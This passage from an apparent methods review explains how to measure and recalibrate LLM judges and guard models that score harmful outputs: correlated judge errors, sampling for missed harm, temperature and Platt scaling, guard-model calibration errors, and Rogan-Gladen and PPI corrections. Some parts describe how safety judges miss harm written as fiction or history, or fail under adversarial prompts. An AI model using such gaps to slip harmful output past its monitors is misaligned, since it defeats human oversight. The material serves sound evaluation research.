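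Small classification decisions can also change a published rate. Bin Safi had to decide how to classify responses that answer the opposite of a harmful request, for example by explaining how to protect card data when the user asked how to steal it. Counting these responses as evasions instead of refusals raised one judge's non-refusal rate by 8.9 percentage points.

Finally, judges score text unlike that in their original tests. GPT-5-mini disagreed with the human hate-speech labels on 6% of texts from GPT-3.5 and 29% of those from OPT, an older model that often produces incoherent text. In the audit, adversarial prompts had a similar effect, because they can produce garbled or oddly framed responses. The audit's four judges were also older than most of those in the more favourable studies. The audit's labels are public, so researchers can test newer judges on the same responses, which would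 help separate the effect of the judges' age from that of the sample's difficulty.

### Why a panel of judges can be wrong together

The audit suggests that judges' errors are often not independent, so taking a vote among several judges may not make up for the unreliability of each one.

Its researchers measured agreement with a concordance score. If p is the share of judges who call a response harmful, the score is

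1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

With four judges, the agreement score is 1 for a unanimous verdict, 0.19 for a three-to-one split and 0 for a tie. On several of the 100 requests, the judges were almost unanimous but mostly wrong. Averaging their scores didn't produce a clear correlation with human ratings either.

The researchers also collected 971 responses from a balanced set that at most one of the four judges got right. If this was the same set of 2,746, as seems likely, independent errors at the judges' average accuracy would have produced only about 600 to 740 such responses. In a related test, the researchers checked each judge on responses that the other three all got wrong. Three of the judges were right on 17%, 23% and 30% of such responses, far below their usual 51% to 59%. A second opinion from a similar judge would therefore often have repeated the mistake. Judges probably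 repeat each other's mistakes less often in general, because the filter selected responses that fool at least one judge.

In Bin Safi's study, three small judges from different companies, with 8 or 9 billion parameters each, erred in the opposite direction by labelling harmful answers as evasions, especially answers written as fiction or history. On the Gemma responses, they chose "compliance" 0, 8 and 51 times out of 900. A majority vote could have found at most eight cases, or 0.9%, compared with 14.2% for the reference judge. Because nearly all of their errors were in the same direction, combining the judges would have made a vulnerable model look safe.

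Model judges don't always share errors. In *Chain of Risk*, the two judges correlated with each other at 0.81 on final answers and with people at 0.82. If they had shared many mistakes that people didn't make, they should have agreed with each other more than with people. But the texts covered a wide range of failures and non-failures, so this is weak evidence about the difficult cases that the audit collected.

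Comparing a panel of judges is more useful for finding a faulty judge than for finding the correct label. Bin Safi recommends publishing how often each judge uses each label. His check covers any label that at least one competent judge gives to 10% or more of responses. It flags another judge if that judge uses the label at most a third as often as the competent judge with the second-highest rate. The check costs nothing, needs no human labels, and would have exposed the judge that never chose "compliance", but it can't detect harm that all the judges miss.

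### How to sample for agreement in the tail

To find out what a judge misses, people have to label some responses that it passed. Bin Safi did this with a sample from each of two sets of 900 responses. Each sample contained about 40 responses that the reference judge had called evasions, 30 that it had called compliance and 18 refusals, plus most or all of the rare cases. Volunteers labelled them without knowing the judge's verdicts or the purpose of the study. Bin Safi then weighted each response by the number of responses in its group divided by the number sampled from that group.

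People found compliance in 27.1% of responses in one set and 28.2% in the other. On the same samples, with the same weights, the reference judge found 16.5% and 14.9%. The judge in this study therefore missed harm, whereas the audit found too many false alarms. The audit could not have detected missed harm, because it discarded every response that StrongREJECT passed. Some of Bin Safi's gap comes from different instructions. The volunteers were told to judge whether the user got what they asked for, even if it was common knowledge, while the judge was told to look for specific, actionable help. The strongest judges came closer to the human figures. Claude Opus 5 found compliance in 25.4% and 23.2% of responses.

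The samples were too small for precise rates. In the Gemma set, each sampled refusal represented 35.8 responses, so relabeling one would move the estimate by 4 percentage points. After weighting, the 89 rated responses gave about as much precision as a random sample of 33, and the 95% confidence interval for human-rated compliance runs from 19% to 41%.

This problem is much worse when harm is rare. Suppose a judge flags 1,000 of 100,000 outputs. A researcher can run a second, very different scorer on the 99,000 outputs the judge passed, hoping it makes different errors, and use its scores to split them into groups. The researcher can then label 1,000 outputs as follows.

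| Group | Outputs | Labelled | People call harmful | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 1,000 | 300 | 66 | 220 |
| Judge passes, second scorer flags | 4,000 | 400 | 20 | 200 |
| Both pass | 95,000 | 300 | 0 | 0 |

The judge's precision is 22%, and its estimated sensitivity is 52% (220 of 420 harmful outputs). The sensitivity estimate is uncertain because finding no harm in 300 outputs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%. In the largest group, that rate would mean 950 harmful outputs and reduce the judge's sensitivity to 16%. To lower that upper limit to about 95, raters would have to label 3,000 outputs and find none harmful. Those labels would cost about $630 at 21 cents each, and the audit collected more than 6,000. A researcher who can afford only a few hundred labels should publish the range of possible sensitivities instead of the 52%.

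This sample measures how many harmful outputs the judge misses. To measure this for the worst outputs, several raters should score each output's severity on a scale. Some of the highest ratings will be mistakes, so a new group of raters should score those outputs again before anyone compares them with the judge's scores. The researcher can then use the same weights as before to calculate what share of the worst 10% by human rating the judge flagged. If the judge will be used on responses to adversarial prompts or in Nepali, the 100,000 outputs have to include those responses in realistic proportions.

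## Recalibrating scores to match human labels

Researchers can use human labels to correct a scorer's numbers as well as to measure how far off they are. To recalibrate the scores without changing the scorer itself, they have people label a sample of scored outputs, calculate how often people call outputs with each score harmful, and replace the score with that frequency. Unlike the prior-shift correction, recalibration doesn't assume that toxic and harmless texts are like those in the reference data, because the frequencies come from the labeled sample.

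### Two classifiers and 2,000 tweets

For their 2020 study of the British election, Vidgen and colleagues collected 8.93 million tweets that mentioned or replied to 2,620 candidates. They scored the tweets with Perspective and with a hate speech classifier published by Davidson and colleagues in 2017. For each classifier they drew 1,000 tweets, 50 from each 0.05-wide band of scores. Oversampling high scores doesn't distort the curve, because it shows how often tweets with a given score are toxic, however common that score is.

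Five trained raters labelled each sample without seeing the scores, and the majority vote decided each label. Each classifier required 5,000 ratings, which comes to about $1,050 at 21 cents each. The raters often disagreed. In the Perspective sample, one called 12 tweets toxic and another called 103 toxic. But every rater's curve was well below Perspective's raw scores, so the scores were clearly too high.

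The researchers fitted the curve with a Bayesian model, which starts from a wide variety of smooth curves and gives more weight to those that fit the labels better. It produces a best curve and a range of plausible ones. The range was narrow for low scores, where raters had called nearly every tweet harmless, and wider between about 0.5 and 0.8, where they disagreed more.

The correction lowered a Perspective score of 0.7 to about 0.2. The hate speech classifier had a worse problem, because its corrected probability never exceeded 0.4, so even a tweet with the highest score was less likely to be hateful than not.

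As a check, Vidgen and colleagues fitted a curve to 80% of the tweets and tested it on the other 20%. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the label (1 for toxic, 0 for harmless), fell from 0.25 to 0.06. These figures are probably for Perspective, and if so, most of the improvement came from lowering the scores overall. Judging by the raters' counts and the fitted curve, between about 6% and 14% of the tweets were toxic. Giving every tweet the same score, equal to the share of tweets that were toxic, would have produced a Brier score between 0.06 and 0.12.

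Recalibration changed the later analysis of when each candidate received abuse. For Ivan Lewis, who received only 3,700 tweets, the choice of threshold affected the timing of the measured abuse as well as the total. Instead of using a threshold, Vidgen and colleagues added up the recalibrated probabilities for each period. Fifty tweets with a probability of 0.2 count as ten toxic tweets, whereas adding up their raw scores of 0.7 would give 35. For Diane Abbott, who received 126,000 tweets, the recalibrated timeline looked much like the one from a threshold of 0.8, so recalibration mattered more for candidates with little data. The paper doesn't check either of Abbott's timelines against human labels for the tweets she received. It also applies one calibration curve to every candidate, which could be wrong if some receive a different kind of abuse.

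### Platt scaling, temperature scaling and isotonic regression

Most recalibration methods work with log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), where s is the score. A score of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and a score of 0.88 has log-odds of about 2.

**Platt scaling** fits two numbers, a and b:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

The researcher chooses the values of a and b that make the human labels most probable, then converts the result back into a score. The number a spreads the scores out or pulls them together, and b moves them all up or down. The prior-shift correction is the special case in which a is 1 and b comes from the two prevalences.

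**Temperature scaling** fixes b at 0 and fits only a, written as 1/T, where T is the temperature. A temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. With T = 2, the log-odds of 0.88 fall from 2 to 1, and the score becomes 0.73. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues made the method popular with *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), where they found that it often worked better than more flexible methods. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026), Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to a statistical test that Cox published in 1958.

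Mattei and Loureiro also warn about small calibration sets. If the scorer makes no mistakes on the set, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which pushes every score to 0 or 1. This can easily happen when harm is rare, because a random sample of 100 outputs may contain nothing harmful, and a scorer that passes all of them will seem completely reliable. One remedy is to keep the temperature at or above 1, but it's better to include some harmful outputs in the set.

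**Isotonic regression** doesn't assume a formula. It finds the step-shaped curve that never falls as the score rises and has the smallest squared error. Suppose people label six outputs, where 1 means harmful:

| Raw score | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| New score | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The labels for 0.5 and 0.7 are in the wrong order, so isotonic regression averages them. This flexibility is useful with enough labels, and in the election study the method gave a curve within the Bayesian model's range. But it is risky at the top of the scale when there are few labels. Here, the method assigns a 100% probability of harm to every score of 0.8 or higher on the basis of two harmful outputs.

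All three methods need human labels, and those labels should come from the kind of text on which the operator will use the scorer.

### A new scale with the same ranking

Platt scaling with a positive a, temperature scaling and the prior-shift correction are all strictly increasing maps, so they keep the outputs in the same order and leave AUROC unchanged. Isotonic regression can create ties, as in the example, but it never ranks a lower-scoring output above a higher-scoring one.

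Recalibration can still change which outputs an operator rejects. Temperature scaling changes no decision at a threshold of 0.5, because a score of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, which remain 0 at any temperature. But with T = 2, a score of 0.88 becomes 0.73, which is below a threshold of 0.8. A recalibrated score of 0.8 corresponds to a raw score of 0.94, so the operator could have made the same decisions by raising the raw threshold to 0.94.

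Recalibration shows where to put the threshold. If missed harm is five times as bad as a wrongful removal, the one-sixth rule puts the threshold at a Perspective score of just under 0.7 on the election tweets. Recalibration only estimates this point, whereas conformal methods aim to guarantee a limit on harm.

A weak ranking limits how informative recalibrated scores can be. If a judge ranks harmful responses barely above harmless ones, as in the Munich and Mila audit, recalibration will give nearly every response about the same score. If a scorer gives the ten worst of 1,000 outputs its lowest scores, those outputs will still have the lowest scores after recalibration.

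Recalibration also can't separate texts that have the same score. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, studied a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and found that 99.8% of its scores were practically 0 or 1. When Na limited false alarms to 1% of harmless texts, the guard kept only about a tenth of its sensitivity. Recalibration could lower the scores of 1 to a more accurate 0.8, but it couldn't show which of those texts were the most dangerous.

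### Nine overconfident guard models

In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 datasets. All nine could check responses, and six could also check prompts.

The researchers measured **expected calibration error** (ECE), the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Confidence here means the probability the guard gives to its own verdict. A researcher sorts the verdicts into bands by confidence (Liu and colleagues used 15), finds the gap in each band, and weights it by the band's share of the outputs:

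ECE = sum over bands of (outputs in band / all outputs) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The average ECE was about 21% for both prompts and responses, and most guards were overconfident. For example, on 1,725 prompts from WildGuardMix, the original Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 2.4% of the safe ones, so it was wrong about 28% of the time. Its ECE was 28.6%, about what a guard would get if it made the same mistakes with 100% confidence in every answer.

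Adversarial prompts made calibration worse. On one such set, WildGuard had a high F1 of 92.8% but an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%. Liu and colleagues also found that ECE varied widely depending on which model wrote the responses. That evidence is weaker, because the ten groups contained only 33 to 69 responses each.

### Calibration without human labels

Operators often have no labels for the kind of text a guard model will classify, so Liu and colleagues tried two methods that need no labels, along with temperature scaling.

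*Calibrate Before Use* (2021) introduced **contextual calibration** to correct GPT-3's preference for certain answers. When given "N/A" in place of a film review, GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%. The method treats the difference from 50% as bias. It divides each answer's probability by that answer's probability for "N/A", then rescales the results to add up to 1. The paper notes that correcting this bias is a different goal from making confidence match accuracy.

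*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) uses a batch of real but unlabelled texts instead of an empty input. It divides each answer's probability by that answer's average probability over the batch.

For a scorer with two verdicts, both methods amount to Platt scaling with a fixed at 1.

| Method | a | b | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior-shift correction | 1 | Set by the two prevalences | An estimate of prevalence |
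| Platt scaling | Fitted | Fitted | Human labels |
| Temperature scaling | 1/T, fitted | 0 | Human labels |
| Isotonic regression | None | None | Human labels |
| Contextual calibration | 1 | Cancels the score of an empty input | Access to the guard's instructions |
| Batch calibration | 1 | Cancels the average score in a batch | Unlabelled texts |

Liu and colleagues fitted each temperature on XSTest, a collection of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, and used the same temperature for all the other datasets. For contextual calibration, they used a single space as the empty input. The table shows the average ECE on four collections of responses and the probability of "safe" that each guard gave to a blank prompt and response.

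| Guard | Blank text rated safe | Raw ECE | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 73.1% | 22.7% | 19.4% | 19.1% | 20.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 99.2% | 23.2% | 20.5% | 30.2% | 23.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% | 24.0% | 22.0% | 30.6% | 23.7% |
| Aegis Defensive | 29.4% | 26.1% | 24.2% | 19.0% | 23.3% |
| Aegis Permissive | 53.1% | 19.4% | 18.9% | 20.0% | 22.1% |
| HarmBench (Llama) | 98.8% | 28.0% | 26.2% | 38.4% | 27.6% |
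| HarmBench (Mistral) | 91.7% | 17.8% | 14.6% | 26.5% | 19.0% |
| MD-Judge | 89.3% | 11.4% | 14.5% | 33.3% | 14.6% |
| WildGuard | 77.7% | 18.8% | 18.3% | 20.8% | 18.6% |
| Average | | 21.3% | 19.8% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Temperature scaling helped eight of the nine guards slightly. Contextual calibration made calibration much worse for the five guards that gave a blank text at least an 89% probability of being safe. Liu and colleagues suggest that an empty input is a poor guide to a guard's bias when the real input has many sentences. A simpler explanation is that the method wrongly assumes a guard should give a blank text a 50% probability of being safe. That target makes sense for film reviews, where "N/A" is neither good nor bad, but a blank response is harmless, so the method adjusts the scores of guards that were right to call it safe.

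Liu and colleagues found contextual calibration the most effective method for prompts, and it lowered the average ECE for five of the six guards. But it raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%, which pushed the average over all six from 21.1% to 21.5%. WildGuard had rated a blank prompt 99.5% safe, so the correction multiplied the odds of "unsafe" by 199, which would raise a 1% score for "unsafe" to 67%. Two of the seven prompt collections contain only unsafe prompts, and on those WildGuard's ECE fell to 0.2% and 0.1%, because a guard that flags almost everything looks perfectly calibrated when every prompt is harmful. On OpenAI's moderation data, where 69% of the prompts are safe, its ECE rose from 33.8% to 58.7%.

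Batch calibration has a similar weakness, because it maps the batch's average score to 0.5. Suppose a perfectly calibrated scorer is used on outputs of which 1% are harmful. Its average score is 0.01, so batch calibration multiplies the odds of harm by 99, and a text with a 10% probability of being harmful gets a score of 0.92. Neither method can safely replace labels when harm is rare.

Recalibration worked better with a few labeled examples from the same collection as the test data. Liu and colleagues refitted the temperature for three versions of Llama Guard on 100 examples from WildGuardMix. Labeling that many would cost $21, at 21 cents per rating and one rating per example. For the original version, ECE on WildGuardMix's test prompts fell from 28.6% to 19.9%, compared with 26.0% after refitting on XSTest. On responses, it fell from 14.2% to 11.6%.

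Even then, the guard missed the same 60.9% of unsafe prompts at a threshold of 0.5. Its error rates imply that its "safe" verdicts were right about 67% of the time and its "unsafe" verdicts about 93%. Temperature scaling treats both kinds of verdict alike, so no single temperature could fit both. Platt scaling could raise all the harm scores through b and change some verdicts, but Liu and colleagues did not test it.

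### How a low calibration error hides the tail

Newer guards have lower calibration errors. Na's own guard, which gives a verdict without written reasoning, had an ECE of 4.3%, and scaling with a single temperature lowered it to 1.5%. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports 8.75% for its own guard and 13.84% for Qwen3Guard. These figures come from different test data, so they don't show which guard is best calibrated. A low ECE is also weak evidence that a guard is well calibrated on rare, serious harm.

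Suppose a scorer is perfectly calibrated on 9,950 of 10,000 outputs. It gives the other 50 a harm score of 0.95, but people call only 35% of them harmful. The error of 0.6 on those outputs adds only 50 / 10,000 × 0.6 = 0.003 to the expected calibration error (ECE). But if an operator rejects outputs that score above 0.9, those 50 may be most of the outputs they reject.

For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also define maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any band. This would reveal the problem if the 50 outputs had their own band. But suppose the scorer is instead 95% sure that 50 outputs are safe, and only 35% of them are. If they share a band with 8,950 well-calibrated "safe" verdicts, the band's gap is only about 0.003, and neither measure will reveal the missed harm.

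Hu tested six general-purpose models as moderators and measured their calibration separately on harmful and benign texts. OLMo-2-7B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.127, nearly the lowest of the six, but its ECE was 0.310 on harmful texts and 0.063 on benign ones. Half the texts were harmful. If only 1% were, its overall ECE would be at most about 0.066, roughly half as large, yet it would still miss 54% of the harmful texts. However, splitting the results this way mixes calibration with accuracy. If a scorer gives a set of texts 0.7 and people label 70% of them harmful, it is perfectly calibrated. On the harmful texts alone, it is right every time but only 0.7 confident, so it appears underconfident.

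Hu also found that fitting one temperature per model cut expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but changed no verdicts. The best temperature for Llama-3.1-8B was 9.0, which turns a confidence of 99% into about 62%. The model's confidence then matched its accuracy much more closely, but it still flagged 85% of benign content.

### Separate calibration for identity groups

A single recalibration curve can fit well on average but poorly for a particular kind of text. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained a small classifier on 160,000 Civil Comments and tested it on 20,000 others. The expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.013 overall, but for comments that mentioned one of eight identity groups it ranged from 0.039 to 0.144, depending on the group. Temperature scaling could not help because the classifier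 was already well calibrated overall, so the best temperature was 1.0, which leaves the scores unchanged.

Some of that difference is probably noise. ECE counts gaps in either direction, so chance errors don't cancel out. The 0.144 comes from 83 comments about Jewish people, sorted into 15 bands. If those comments were spread evenly across the bands, a perfectly calibrated classifier would still have an ECE of about 0.13. Most scores are near zero, so the ECE due to chance is probably lower, but comparing 83 comments with the 18,217 that mention no group is still unfair.

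The differences in error rates are better evidence. The classifier's error rate was 19.9 percentage points higher for comments mentioning white people than for comments mentioning no group. It gave a score of 0.91 to a harmless comment about someone's skin being "white like the Clintons."

Surana then tried a separate threshold for each group, chosen to bring its error rate closer to that of the other comments. The gap for comments about white people fell from 19.9 to 19.7 points, a difference of about one comment. For comments about Muslims it rose from 9.3 to 11.2 points, but that is only about five comments, so the thresholds may not really have made things worse. They clearly didn't solve the problem, though, probably because the classifier's ranking was poor. Its AUROC was 0.763 among comments about white people, compared with 0.940 overall, and changing the threshold doesn't change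 the ranking.

Sending uncertain cases to people helped unevenly too. When Surana set aside the 30% of comments on which the classifier was least confident, the overall error rate fell from 5.35% to 0.75%, but the gap for comments about white people was still 11.4 points. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) found a similar limit in language models that classify hate speech. The models missed abuse of women in sentences they flagged when the target was another group. They were about equally confident in their mistakes about each group, so a confidence threshold did not close the gap.

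**Multicalibration** goes further than group thresholds by correcting scores within many overlapping groups at once. A typical method finds the group and score band with the largest gap between scores and labels, corrects the scores there, and repeats. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) tests such a method on 447,998 Civil Comments with 13 identity groups. In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) describe a version that works without specified protected groups, and report that Meta uses it in hundreds of models.

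Unlike a single curve, multicalibration can change the ranking of texts. If it lowers a score of 0.8 to 0.3 for a harmless mention of a group, and a score of 0.7 to 0.5 for another text, the two texts swap places. This makes it more promising than temperature scaling for reducing the false alarms that identity terms cause, but it needs many more labels. Fifty labels in each of ten score bands for 13 groups would take up to 6,500 labels, and the highest bands for a small group may not contain 50 texts.

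People sometimes judge a text using information it doesn't contain. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) asked people about slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed, with 100 examples for each slur. Whether they wanted to label a text as hate speech depended on whether they assumed the author belonged to the group. Perspective gives the text the same score either way. Recalibration can match that score to either set of judgements or to their average, but matching both sets would require knowing who wrote the text.

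## Correcting a reported rate of harmful outputs

Recalibration gives each output a more accurate score, but developers often need only the share of a model's outputs that people would call harmful. They can estimate that share by correcting the scorer's count, without changing the scorer or its threshold. Multiplying the count by the scorer's precision, as the Munich and Mila audit did with success rates, removes false alarms but leaves out the harmful outputs that the scorer missed. Two methods account for both kinds of error. The Rogan-Gladen estimator calculates the share from the scorer's count and error rates, while prediction-powered inference starts from a human-labelled sample and uses the scorer to make the estimate more precise.

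### Working backwards from the flagged rate

Rogan and Gladen derived their formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied it to model judges. A scorer flags some harmful outputs correctly and some harmless ones by mistake, so

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

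Grouping the terms that contain the true rate gives

flagged rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate

and solving for the true rate gives the estimator:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator is the flagged rate minus the share of harmless outputs that the scorer flags. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless outputs equally often.

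The scorer in the earlier precision example has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98. If it flags 2.88% of outputs, the true rate is (0.0288 − 0.02) / 0.88, or 1%. The uncorrected figure is almost three times the true rate. But the developer has to estimate the sensitivity and specificity from human labels, and a small error in the specificity makes the corrected rate badly wrong.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected rate |
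|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.0% |
| 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.1% |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.1% |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | −0.1% |

The true rate cannot be negative, but a developer who rounds a negative estimate up to zero will report that the model produces no harmful outputs. When 1% of outputs are harmful, a small error in specificity changes the estimate about 99 times as much as an equal error in sensitivity, because there are 99 harmless outputs for every harmful one.

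### Labelling enough harmless outputs

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the estimate:

variance = [F(1 − F)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

Here θ is the true rate of harmful outputs, F is the fraction of n unlabelled outputs that the scorer flags, and Se and Sp are the scorer's sensitivity and specificity, estimated from m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless outputs that people have labelled.

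In the example, estimating sensitivity from 100 harmful outputs adds a margin of error of 0.07 percentage points at 95% confidence. Estimating specificity from 100 harmless outputs adds 3.1 points, which is three times the true rate. Reducing the specificity margin to 0.5 points takes about 3,800 harmless outputs, which cost $800 to rate at 21 cents per rating. Reducing it to 0.2 points takes about 24,000, which cost $5,000.

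A calibration set that works for a common outcome can be far too small for a rare one. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often reviewers made similar points, with 70 labelled positives and 94 labelled negatives. The judge wrongly flagged three of the 94 negatives, which is consistent with a false-positive rate from about 1% to 9%.

Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten harmful and ten harmless outputs, then dividing the remaining budget between the two kinds to minimise the margin of error. In the example above, their shortcut formula gives about 15 harmless outputs for each harmful one, while minimising the full variance gives about 46. The shortcut uses the flagged rate in place of the true rate, and the two rates differ greatly when harm is rare.

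*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest has a language model label a daily sample of what its users see. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate, and applies the Rogan-Gladen correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. This rule is sensible but hard to check when harmful content is rare. To report a measured rate of 0.1% without correction, the false-positive rate would have to be below 0.01%, and confirming that takes about 30,000 harmless items with no false positives.

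Lee and colleagues tested the correction in simulations of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 unlabelled answers and 200 labelled ones. The judge rated correctness rather than harm, but the mathematics is the same. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 21 true rates from 0% to 100%. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw rate almost never did, except at a few true rates.

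An interval can pass this test and still be too wide to be useful. At a true rate of 1%, this judge and calibration set give a margin of about 16 points, so the data would be consistent with any rate of harmful outputs from 0% to 15%.

The developer could instead ignore the scorer and have people label a random sample of outputs. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction does better than this, assuming unlimited unlabelled outputs. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% when half the outputs are harmful, and about 99% when 1% are. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

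### Starting from the human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) keeps the human-labelled random sample and adjusts it. The scorer runs on the sample and on all the other outputs, and then

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate in the rest − flagged rate in the sample)

The adjustment corrects for a sample that happens to contain too many or too few texts that the scorer flags. The original method sets the weight λ to 1. A later version, PPI++, uses the λ that gives the lowest variance.

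Suppose people label 4,000 outputs and call 50 (1.25%) harmful. The scorer flags 3.10% of this sample and 2.88% of the other 100,000 outputs, so the sample probably contains slightly more harm than the rest. The best weight for this scorer is about 0.3, so the corrected estimate is 1.25% + 0.3 × (2.88% − 3.10%), or 1.18%.

The next table compares the margins of error that 4,000 human labels give when the true rate is 1%.

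| Method | Margin of error at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ±0.52 points |
| PPI with λ = 1 | ±0.46 points |
| Human labels alone | ±0.31 points |
| PPI++ | ±0.26 points |
| Human labels, with 1,200 of the 4,000 on flagged outputs | ±0.14 points |

Rogan-Gladen and the original PPI both give worse estimates than the human labels alone. PPI++ gives better estimates, but the improvement is only about the same as increasing the number of labels from 4,000 to 5,400. If half the outputs were harmful, the same scorer would help about as much as increasing the number of labels from 4,000 to 16,000.

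The best method in the table uses the scorer only to choose which outputs people read, with weights like Bin Safi's. People label 1,200 outputs that the scorer flagged and 2,800 that it did not. The margin is approximate, because the 2,800 would include only about three harmful outputs. Pinterest's sampling is similar, and Dobi and colleagues report that favouring high-risk content raised the share of violations in the labelled sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

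*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge that beats guessing. It also shows that no method is more precise than PPI++ in large samples when the verdicts are yes-or-no and the outputs that people label are chosen at random. In the paper's simulations, when sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan-Gladen's intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

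They also found a large difference on real data. With 40 to 50 human labels for each pair of chatbots, Rogan-Gladen's intervals for the win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide on average, too wide to rule out most possible win rates, while PPI++'s were 27 to 30 points wide. The simulations used true rates of 10% or higher, so they don't directly cover rare harm.

### Reusing one calibration set for several models

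These comparisons assume that people labelled a random sample of the outputs being evaluated, but developers would often prefer to reuse old labels. In that case, Rogan-Gladen still works if the true rate changes, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The original PPI requires the gap between the flagged rate and the human rate to stay the same, and that gap normally changes when the true rate does.

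Suppose the labeled outputs come from an older model with a true rate of 5%, and the new model's true rate is 1%. The scorer has the same error rates on both models and flags 6.40% of the old outputs and 2.88% of the new ones. Rogan-Gladen gives the correct 1%. PPI with a weight of 1 gives 5% + 2.88% − 6.40%, or 1.48%, and PPI++ with a weight tuned on the old outputs gives about 2.6%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen for this reason, even though it is less precise.

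That advantage disappears if the scorer's error rates differ between models. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the resulting bias:

bias = [θ × (new sensitivity − old sensitivity) + (1 − θ) × (old specificity − new specificity)] / old J

When harm is rare, nearly all of the bias comes from specificity. If specificity falls from 0.98 on the old model's outputs to 0.97 on the new one's, the scorer raises one extra false alarm per hundred harmless outputs. If both models have a true rate of 1%, correcting the new model's rate with the old specificity gives 2.1%, which makes the new model look about twice as harmful as the old one.

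Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that reusing a calibration set across models can reverse a comparison between them. In the study, LLM judges marked exam answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate in biology, but the judge Mistral Large was much worse at marking its answers, with a J of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Rogan-Gladen with a shared calibration set put Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval: 19 to 49). PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overestimated its lead at 15 points.

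Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values. But a small difference doesn't guarantee that reuse is safe. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the interval for the difference in J included zero. After Rogan-Gladen correction, Gemma was still 9 points behind, and the interval for that gap excluded zero.

Error rates can also depend on the length of the text. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of judges that decide whether web agents completed their tasks. The sensitivity of three judges fell from 84–88% on the shortest third of the agents' runs to 18–48% on the longest third. Ameur and colleagues also ran a partly simulated test of four agents. The Rogan-Gladen correction was off by as much as 24.5 points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts, even with the exact average error rates. The test shows that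 such failures are possible when error rates vary this much, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

Their remedy is to have people label some of the new outputs, chosen at random with known probabilities, and to combine those labels with the judge's verdicts in a more general form of PPI. This kept the bias below 0.3 points. Auditors should fix the number of outputs in advance or use intervals designed for repeated checking. When Ameur and colleagues simulated checking an ordinary 95% interval after each of 3,000 outputs, all the intervals in a run contained the true rate only 54% of the time.

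### Error rates known only within bounds

A developer who can't label the new outputs can still report a range for the true rate. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) explains that bounds on sensitivity and specificity lead to bounds on prevalence. If sensitivity is between 0.85 and 0.95 and specificity is between 0.975 and 0.985, a flagged rate of 2.88% means a true rate between 0.4% and 1.7%.

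Some outputs may be unlike anything in the calibration set. For these, Ameur and colleagues allow for anywhere from none to all of them being harmful. This avoids guessing, but if 5% of the outputs are like this, the range for the overall harm rate is at least 5 percentage points wide, which is not much use for estimating a rate of 1%.

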